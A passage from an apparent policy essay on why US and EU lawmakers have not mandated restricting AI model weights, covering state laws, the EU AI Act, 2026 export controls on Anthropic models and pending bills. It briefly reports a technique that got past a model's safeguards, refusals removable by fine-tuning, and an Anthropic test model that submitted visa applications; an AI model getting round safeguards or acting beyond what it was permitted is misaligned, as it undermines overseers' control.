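Safety laws can therefore pass without a disaster, but a disaster matters more when a rule would be expensive for a powerful industry. The attacks of autumn 2026 may yet lead to a law. Congress took about eight months to act after the poisonings of 1937, and by 6 December only about six weeks had passed since Black October got its name.

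## The explanation from ordinary legislative inaction, tested against the European Union

The failure of these proposals may need no special explanation. Most bills fail, whatever their subject, and Congress has passed very few AI laws. A mandate could also seem unnecessary while the leading American developers kept their best models closed by choice. On this view, a rule on publishing weights needed unusual pressure to become law and never got it. The European Union is a good test of this view because it passed a large AI law in 2024.

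### How many AI bills become law

Members of Congress introduced more than 150 AI bills in 2023 and 2024 and passed none of them, according to VCU RISE, a research institute at Virginia Commonwealth University. If each bill had a 2% chance of passing, the chance of all 150 failing would be only about 5%, so the typical bill's chance was probably even lower. With chances that low, the ENFORCE Act was likely to expire whatever it contained.

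State legislatures pass far more. The state figures below come from MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a page by a firm that tracks bills.

| Legislature | AI bills introduced | Became law |
|---|---|---|
| Congress, 2023–2024 | More than 150 | 0 |
| States, 2024 | 635 | 99 (16%) |
| States, 2025 | 1,208 | 145 (12%) |

States enact less than 15% of all bills on average, so AI bills do about as well there as bills on other subjects.

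The current Congress has done little better than the last one. As of 3 August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of selected bills, showed only one that had become law, the Take It Down Act on sexual images. But Congress often adds provisions to bills it has to pass anyway. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* notes that the annual defense law for 2026 included rules on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. A count of separate bills misses such provisions, and a mandate could have passed the same way.

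Congress was interested in AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 18 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2022 and 131 in 2023. But passing a law is difficult because it takes so many steps. A bill has to get through a committee and a floor vote in each chamber and then past the president. Even with an 80% chance at each of these five steps, it would fail about two times out of three. Publishing weights remains legal unless the law changes, so opponents of a mandate only have to block it at one step.

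Low odds of passage are a reason to expect a bill to fail, but they don't explain why it fails. Some of the more than 150 AI bills in Congress may have failed because of lobbying or thin evidence, so this explanation overlaps with the others. It also can't explain why almost nobody in Congress drafted a ban on publishing weights. Introducing a bill takes a member very little effort, and members introduced all those AI bills even though hardly any had a chance.

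### Models that stayed closed by choice

The claim that a mandate seemed unnecessary is more plausible for 2026 than for earlier years. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that by September most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, so an American ban would have changed little.

In 2023 and 2024, however, Meta was publishing the weights of its best models. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1 405B, which was close to the best closed models of the day. California's legislature passed SB 1047 about a month later, so anyone in Sacramento who worried about open weights had a current example.

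Voluntary restraint is also a weak substitute for a rule. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only vetted organizations access to its Mythos model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report comparing American and foreign rules for frontier AI, observes that this decision was entirely the developer's and that another company might have decided differently. Keeping model weights private is likewise up to each developer.

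### What California, New York and Illinois passed

Three states have passed laws specifically about frontier models. California's SB 53 came from Scott Wiener, the senator who had written SB 1047. All three laws require large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce the risk of catastrophe, and to report serious incidents to the state.

| Law | Signed | Other duties | Stronger provisions dropped on the way |
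|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | September 2025 | Reports on new models, whistleblower protection | Compulsory outside evaluation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | December 2025 | Filings on ownership and business information | Ban on deploying models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe; compulsory outside evaluation |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | 2026 | Independent audits, whistleblower protection | Audits stayed in |

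None of these laws controls how a developer releases a model. Suppose that Alder, the hypothetical company whose model can help attack power grids, has more than $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for the main duties in California and New York. It would have to describe its safety tests and its plans for reducing the risk, but it could then publish the weights. Its framework would also have to explain how it protects the weights from theft, even though these laws would allow it to publish them.

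The laws might still hold a developer to limits it had set for itself. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that compulsory transparency is the right way to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. It adds that such laws hold developers to their safety commitments. If Alder's framework promised never to publish a model like this one, the state could penalize Alder for breaking the promise, but Alder writes the framework and can revise it.

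*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma, because the law makes companies produce the evidence and lets the government check it. This approach is reasonable, but it postpones questions such as whether anyone may publish a dangerous model.

CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies were already doing became law. No newer bill in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains anything like SB 1047's shutdown requirement. The ACLU (2026) and Brown University analyzed 1,804 state and federal AI bills from 2023 to early 2025 and found that lawmakers often borrow and refine language from other bills. CSIS suspects that SB 53 became the template after it passed in a mild form, and that the bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moved toward it.

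New York is the most informative case. According to *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025), the version of RAISE that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a large model in the state if doing so created an unreasonable risk of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A file on the open internet is available in New York, so the clause could have stopped Alder from publishing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended version does not contain the clause. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* attributes RAISE's closer match with California's law to the governor's amendments.

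Legislators in two large states voted for a rule that could have kept some weights private, and both times the governor stopped it out of concern for AI companies. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) describes governors vetoing or derailing broader state AI bills because they thought the bills were too hard on the industry. Ordinary inaction does not easily explain these failures, since most failed bills die in committee, whereas the two states' bills passed both houses.

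CSIS thinks limits on deployment were dropped probably in part because industry opposed them and in part because they seemed too prescriptive. If so, the pattern in the states supports the lobbying explanation, but the lobbying came from frontier developers in general, since a ban on risky deployment would have restricted closed models as well as open ones.

### Attempts to override state law

Since 2025 the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried to use federal law to override, or preempt, state rules on AI. They mainly argue that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies down. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House hearing that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending around the country and that California and New York should not set policy for everyone else (Thierer, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*).

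The broadest attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, which its supporters put into the 2025 budget bill and later offered to cut to five years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) counts two failed attempts in Congress by the spring of 2026. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order instead. It set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some federal funding.

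An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California, New York and Illinois kept theirs. The threat of preemption may still have made governors more careful, but this is only a guess based on the timing. Hochul signed RAISE in the month of the order, and a law nearly identical to California's is easier to defend against the charge of creating a patchwork. Preemption can't explain the earlier failures, because the campaign for it began months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

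A more lasting effect is that safety rules and preemption of state laws have become linked in Congress. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June 2026, would write much of the state laws into federal law and block states from regulating AI development for three years. Members who want only one of these provisions may reject the bill because of the other.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft would preempt state laws that specifically regulate the development of a model, but not laws about distributing or using AI systems. A state licensing requirement for training would probably be preempted. A state rule against publishing weights might survive because publication is a way of distributing a model, though developers would argue otherwise in court.

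If Congress does nothing, the three state laws may become the national standard anyway. The George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common rules wherever they operate. That standard would not limit the publication of model weights.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU did pass a law on AI. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the European Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. The rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and include the ones behind ChatGPT, took effect on 2 August 2025.

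Every developer that offers such a model in the EU must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, respect copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts open-source models from the first two duties if the developer publishes the weights and the license lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a license does not qualify if it allows only research or makes very large companies ask for permission.

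The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk, and the Commission can also designate models trained with fewer. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft, whether or not they publish the weights.

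The Act's drafters knew that publication is permanent. The preamble says that early notice to the Commission is especially valuable for models that a developer plans to release as open source, because compliance may be harder after release. The drafters could have banned such releases, but they chose to require notification instead.

The Act does contain one power close to a mandate. If a model breaks the rules or poses a serious risk, the Commission can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If officials had Alder's test results, they might well use this power to stop a release. But they would have to act against one model at a time, ideally before publication, because no general rule requires models above a certain level to stay closed.

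### The French, German and Italian paper

The Commission's original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Parliament added some in June 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. These rules covered what Parliament called foundation models, including open-source ones, and required their developers to identify and reduce risks. National governments also had to agree to the final text, and CSIS notes that their representatives were reluctant from the start to put duties on frontier developers.

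In November 2023, less than a month before the negotiations were due to end, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish a model card, a short description of what a model can do and where it fails, and would at first face no penalties for breaking the code. The governments argued that the danger lies in how people use AI rather than in the technology itself, so the law should regulate applications.

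France's position owed a lot to Mistral, a Paris start-up that published the weights of its models. Two of its three founders had worked on LLaMA at Meta. Cédric O, an adviser to Mistral who had been France's digital minister until 2022, warned that the Act could kill the company. Germany also had a start-up to protect, Aleph Alpha. Both governments feared that strict rules would leave Europe dependent on American models. On 8 December, the day negotiators reached their agreement, Mistral posted a torrent link for its new model, Mixtral.

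The campaign partly succeeded. Binding duties stayed in the law, but the full set applied only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, far more than Mistral had used for Mixtral. Smaller open-source models were exempt from most of the documentation requirements. France kept asking for changes until member states approved the text unanimously in February 2024.

Later that month Mistral launched Mistral Large, its most capable model, without publishing the weights, and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of Parliament complained that the company had used open source and European independence as arguments while negotiating with a large American company. Mistral clearly had commercial reasons, in part, for defending open weights, though it kept publishing the weights of other models.

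The paper cannot have defeated a European structured-access mandate, because nobody in the negotiations had proposed one. According to CSIS, even the members of Parliament who wanted the strictest rules never considered a compulsory power to shut models down. Experts told CSIS that committed European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time.

### What the code of practice asks of open-weight developers

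The Act's duties for systemic-risk models are short and vague, so independent experts wrote a code of practice to fill in the details. The Commission published it in July 2025. Neither the code nor the Commission's guidelines bind companies or courts, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains, but together they are the most authoritative reading of the law until a court rules. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act.

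Under the safety chapter, developers should decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and release a model only if it stays below that level. Safeguards should withstand attacks such as malicious fine-tuning, given how the developer plans to release the model, which is hard for an open-weight developer to achieve. The code's examples of safeguards include limiting an API to vetted users and not offering the weights for download at first. Structured access is therefore an option under the code, for the developer to choose if nothing else reduces the risk enough.

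Alder, whose model loses its refusals after cheap fine-tuning, could not honestly publish under the code unless it found a better safeguard.

Elsewhere the code makes allowances for open weights. Developers must protect a model's weights from theft only until they publish them, and need not protect them at all if a more capable model is already available for download. The second exception is based on marginal risk, and as in NTIA's test, the baseline changes with every release.

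Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, saying the code went beyond the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it can argue for its own way of complying.

### How the European case bears on the other explanations

The EU's charter protects freedom of expression but gives legislators more room to restrict it than the First Amendment does, and European developers can't rely on American cases about source code. The EU also doesn't have the kind of gridlock that stops most federal bills in Washington. If free speech law or gridlock were the main obstacle, the EU should have restricted the publication of model weights more than the United States did. It went further on almost everything else, with a lower computing threshold, more kinds of risk and heavier duties, but publishing weights remained legal.

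This weakens both explanations without refuting them. Neither obstacle was necessary for the proposals to fail, but American courts might have struck down a ban on First Amendment grounds even if nobody in Europe wanted one.

The European case weakens the usual explanation based on competition with China. The governments that resisted the AI Act mainly feared American companies, and Chinese models played little part in the 2023 debate. A broader explanation, that governments protect open-weight developers they see as national champions, whoever the rival is, fits both places well.

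The lobbying explanation holds up in the European Union, with the same limit as in America. Mistral and its allies softened the rules with help from a former minister, but there was no proposed ban for them to defeat. At most, legislators on both sides of the Atlantic may have known that a ban would provoke a bigger fight.

The EU's choices also fit the explanation from weak evidence. Negotiators finished before RAND and OpenAI had published their experiments on biological weapons. They required developers to look for risks without assuming what the tests would find, which is natural when the danger is uncertain. The EU also passed its law without a catastrophe to prompt it, though the law burdens open-weight developers much less than a ban on publishing weights would.

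Enforcement was a more serious problem for Europe than for the United States, because most frontier developers are based outside Europe. The Commission can fine them and keep their products off the European market, but it can't stop a company in California or Hangzhou from posting model weights online. European legislators had good reason to think that a ban would achieve little if Europe acted alone.

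Europe is only a partly independent test, however. CSIS describes the American and European rules as products of the same network of companies, researchers and campaigners. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then led the group that wrote the European code's measures for reducing technical risks. Legislators in Brussels and Sacramento heard from many of the same people, so the fact that both left open weights legal is weaker evidence than two independent decisions would be.

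## What the 2026 restrictions on closed models show

Events in Washington in 2026 are a better test because officials' view of the danger changed much faster than the other factors. The Trump administration still disliked regulation and wanted to beat China, but that spring its officials became convinced that certain new models were dangerously good at hacking. If they had left release decisions to developers mainly because the evidence of danger was weak, this change should have led them to restrict dangerous models, whether open or closed. If they had other reasons for leaving open weights alone, it should have led them to restrict only closed models.

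### The June order on voluntary reviews

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how the company gave access only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies and agencies that would use the model to fix their own systems. Anthropic chose the members itself.

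By early May the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials compared their plan to an "FDA for AI".

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed the signing, saying he did not like "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer's other partners got it. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials wanted 14 days and that the final order allowed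 30.

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get access next.

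All of this is voluntary. The order also says that its section on frontier models does not authorize compulsory licensing for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models. Alder, the hypothetical company whose model can help attack power grids, could have declined to take part and published the model's weights the same day.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow, or the reviews are too short. The criteria are narrow in at least one way. They cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a virus but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

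### The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was available to most people, and Mythos 5, which it mostly restricted to vetted organizations. Officials had already tried and failed to stop a release, according to an Axios report quoted by 9to5Mac.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models.

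The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to all developers would stop nearly all new frontier releases.

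Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. But the government had given the company only verbal evidence and published none, so outsiders could not check either side's account.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains the letter's two legal grounds. One was a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets Commerce require a license when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

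Both grounds were weak. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill pending in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the department lacks it. The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, while the letter covered foreigners from every country. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

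On 26 June Commerce let selected American organizations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

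### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to the public on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead released them to a small group of partners and told officials who the partners were. The Next Web (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the government approved access customer by customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argues that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

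OpenAI's own tests help explain why officials were worried. Sol, the strongest of the new models, was competitive with an earlier version of Mythos on one hacking benchmark while producing only about a third as much text. It also found flaws in the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers. OpenAI rated Sol below its highest level of cyber risk because it did not turn those flaws into a complete working attack on its own, but the government still delayed it.

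The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July. Later that month, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for their lists of partners, under a program called Gold Eagle. In The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, a White House official denies that the government approves releases and says companies take part voluntarily.

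The framework required by the June order was ready in early August, but the White House decided to show it only to selected companies (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Axios outlined it in *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Companies can submit closed models for review on agreed security terms. The text explicitly says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once they are released.

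### Release approval in December 2026

In the autumn Trump added a task force, the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its name follows a 29 September order, described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaced the term "artificial intelligence". That September the heads of AI companies had also signed an accord with Trump that he called "morally binding".

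The SI Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report on AI risk but discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). One of its vice chairs is building a system for companies to warn the government about break-ins, jailbreaks and similar problems. Its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

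In December 2026, a developer with a new closed model faces a procedure that exists mostly in unpublished documents. The developer can ask whether the model is capable enough to be covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and agree on a list of early partners. No statute requires the developer to do any of this or to wait for an answer, but the developer knows what happened to Fable 5 three days after its release.

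### Why analysts call this de facto licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing regime. It points out that the administration now sets the standards for powerful models, decides who gets them early and decides when the public may have them. On this view, companies comply because of the threat behind the government's requests. OpenAI agreed to such a request two weeks after the government took a competitor's product off the market.

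| | Commerce order of 12 June | GPT-5.6 preview | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Binding license requirement | Request | Voluntary review |
| Models | Two from Anthropic | Three from OpenAI | Closed models that developers submit |
| Delay for the public | 18 days | 12 days | Depends on the review |
| Published criteria | None | None | None |

Only the Commerce order was strictly a license requirement. The other two are closer to inspections that a company could refuse at its own risk. The size of that risk depends partly on whether courts would uphold another order like the one Commerce issued on 12 June and withdrew after 18 days. I would still be surprised if a large developer took that risk.

 

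Critics of the arrangement mostly accept that the government needs some power to stop a dangerous release. The Center for American Progress grants that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to a president doing this in secret and without authority from Congress. It warns that under such a system, officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but exclude the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while a competitor launches.

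Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, objects that even if the order against Fable was justified, the problem apparently caught the government by surprise, and the government resorted to powers not designed for AI and gave the company no due process. Anthropic similarly wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair "statutory process".

A company that has accepted a request also has little to challenge in court, whereas it could sue over an order, as Anthropic's customer did. By its own terms, the June executive order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that disagrees with the NSA's verdict on its model has no claim under the order itself.

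Allies had even less say. Chatham House notes that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiations, but that the EU lost it within days.

In the government's defense, Congress had not passed broader safety rules, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* observes that without them, Commerce may have no option except private, one-off orders.

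### Whether the quarrel with Anthropic explains the order

All this would reveal little about the effect of evidence if the government was simply punishing Anthropic. The two had been fighting since early 2026, when talks about military use of the company's models broke down and the Pentagon made Anthropic the first American company to be labeled a supply-chain risk. On 5 June, a week before the Commerce order, a national security directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. The German broadcaster DW presented the Commerce order as a major escalation of this conflict. Commerce also left GPT-5.5 alone, which is suspicious if Anthropic is right that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws.

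However, the White House was planning reviews of frontier models in general by early May, and in June it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. OpenAI may have agreed because it feared the same treatment as Anthropic, but the government would have had no reason to ask if it had cared only about hurting Anthropic. The complaint about Fable came from researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that had little to gain from a campaign against it. Anthropic's engineers were also reportedly helping the NSA use Mythos against adversaries, so at least part of the government had seen what the model could do.

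The quarrel may well explain why Anthropic got a sweeping order and OpenAI got a request, but it can't explain the whole change of policy. The companies may also have been treated differently because Fable was already public, while OpenAI had shown officials its models before launch. Commerce's internal records could help explain the difference, especially any test of whether the Amazon technique worked on other companies' models.

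### What moved officials

Less than three months after the announcement of Mythos, an administration that had promised to leave AI alone had set up a review system and restricted models from two leading developers. It did so without a new law, even though nobody had died. This response is the best support so far for the view that mandates failed partly because the evidence of danger was weak.

Officials reacted to demonstrations of what a model could do, though, and did not wait for proof of marginal risk. Nobody ran a trial like the experiments of 2024 to compare hackers who had Mythos with hackers who had a search engine. According to Anthropic, the flaws found with the Amazon technique added nothing to what other models offered. If so, the order would have failed the test that NTIA set for open weights.

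Officials may also find evidence about hacking more persuasive than evidence about biology. Anyone with the right software can check whether an attack works, but a recipe for a virus cannot be checked safely. Government computers are among the targets of hacking. That would explain why the worrying biology results of 2025 had not produced a similar response.

Mythos also changed some minds in Congress. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote that it motivated her to support the Great American AI Act, the bipartisan draft that would also override some state laws. But the draft, as Bullock describes it, is far from a mandate for structured access. It would require developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits, and it is not clear what would happen if an auditor found their precautions inadequate. A president can issue an executive order alone, and the order is easy to reverse,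 so fast action by the president is weak evidence that Congress would have acted as fast.

### Why open weights stayed exempt

Commerce pulled Fable 5 because one technique got past some of its safeguards. Anyone can remove all the safeguards of an open-weight model, yet the August framework did not cover those models. The government therefore treated evidence of danger as enough to restrict hosted models, but did not extend the restrictions to downloadable ones.

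Officials may have exempted open models partly because they had seen the most dangerous abilities only in closed ones. Even Kimi K3, released in July, was well behind the best closed models at hacking. But a capability threshold would have left weaker open models unrestricted anyway, so officials didn't need to exempt open models as a class. The exemption suggests that they had another reason, or at least wanted to reassure open-weight developers.

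The explanation is partly enforcement. The June restrictions worked because Anthropic and OpenAI could switch off access to their models, which nobody can do for downloaded copies. The framework also depends on companies wanting good relations with the government, and a source told Axios that "China doesn't care about that". Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said the framework was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models such as K3.

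None of this applies to an American open-weight model before publication, when the NSA could test it the same way it tests a closed one. The framework could have invited American developers to submit their models then, without claiming any power over copies already in circulation.

Rivalry with China is a possible reason for not doing so, since the administration wanted American open models to spread. But Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that the exemption could also boost Chinese developers, which is probably not what the administration wants. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks officials seem more afraid of a few closed American companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition. If Chan is right, the exemption had more to do with competition within the United States than with China.

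Lobbying may also have helped secure the explicit exemption for open models in August. The technology industry's open letter in defense of open weights appeared on 24 July, less than two weeks before the White House finished the framework, and calls from industry had reportedly helped to delay and weaken the order in May. But officials had decided against a mandate before the letter or K3 appeared, since the May draft, two months earlier, already ruled out compulsory licensing for publishing a model. Dated drafts of the framework would show when officials added the sentence about open models, but the White House has kept even the final version secret.

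## What could bring a mandate about: conditions and pending bills

A president can drop the August framework as easily as he adopted it, so a lasting mandate requires a law. In early December 2026, five texts were circulating in Washington: two bills, a discussion draft from three members of the House, an unpublished Senate draft and a proposal by Anthropic. All five would let the government stop the release of a dangerous model. Whether any would also end the publication of frontier weights depends on details such as who runs the tests and whether the danger has to be imminent.

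### The pending texts

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of these bills. In seven weeks, its sponsors turned the frontier-model part of the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft from June 2026, into a bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). His cosponsors included Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

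The July version applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that this total includes any later substantial modification. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would therefore become a frontier model if a company modified it using another 2 × 10^25. All developers of frontier models would have had to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The largest developers, roughly five companies, would also have had to hire a licensed outside organization to assess them continuously.

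The bill's strongest provision let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary first had to find an imminent risk that a single incident would kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. A provisional order lasted 45 days and a final order 90, renewable only on a new finding. Trahan's later revision keeps a blocking power but sets no binding federal safety standards, so Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three proposals they compare. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

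The SAFE AI Act is stricter. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, published an outline of it on 19 November and the draft text on 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before the company used it internally or released it. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve, a power that no earlier bill had included.

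*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a separate emergency power for models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The Secretary would get this power almost at once, while most of the other measures would start 18 months later.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would create a full licensing system, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff had been moving in this direction for months. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted a law to require them everywhere.

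Less is public about the Senate negotiators' draft. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, has been working on it with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Reuters' sources described a duty of care requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should test the models, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

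In October, Politico published a confidential version of the draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the developers they evaluate could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

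| Text | Who tests | Who can block a release | On what standard | Could open-weight developers comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organizations | The government; the Secretary of Commerce in the July version | No binding safety standards; imminent catastrophe in the July version | Probably, in most cases |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Secretary of Commerce | Government safety standards, or unacceptable danger | Only if the standards allow for removable safeguards |
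| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | The regulator, by withholding approval | Conditions for a license | Only if the license does not require control after release |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Still in dispute in September | The government, subject to challenge in court | An unsafe model; developers also owe a duty of care | Depends on how courts apply the duty |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | The government, after convincing a court | Foreseeable, imminent catastrophe of three kinds | Probably, in most cases |

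### Why an emergency power does little about published weights

A government that can act only against an imminent catastrophe has much more control over hosted models than over published ones. Suppose Alder, the hypothetical company whose model can help attack power grids, keeps the model on its own servers. Officials can wait until they learn of a planned attack and then order Alder to switch the model off. If Alder has published the weights, the same order would not stop the attackers, because they have their own copy.

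To stop Alder, officials would have to act before publication, when they know what the model can do but may not know of anyone who intends to use it. Alder's lawyers would argue that a catastrophe is possible but not imminent, and a court might well agree. The July version of FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft would therefore probably leave most open-weight developers free to publish, even when their models are dangerous.

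Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft for a related reason. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. In June the Commerce Department needed only a letter to restrict two Anthropic models, but under the draft it would first have to persuade a judge. Court review would make officials show their evidence, but a slow procedure does more harm when the release is irreversible.

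*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rewrite the part of the draft on overriding state laws because the wording was "not precise enough".

Like the European Commission's power to withdraw a model, a power to stop one model at a time is not a structured-access mandate, because a developer can publish until an official decides to intervene.

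### How a bill could end open release without naming it

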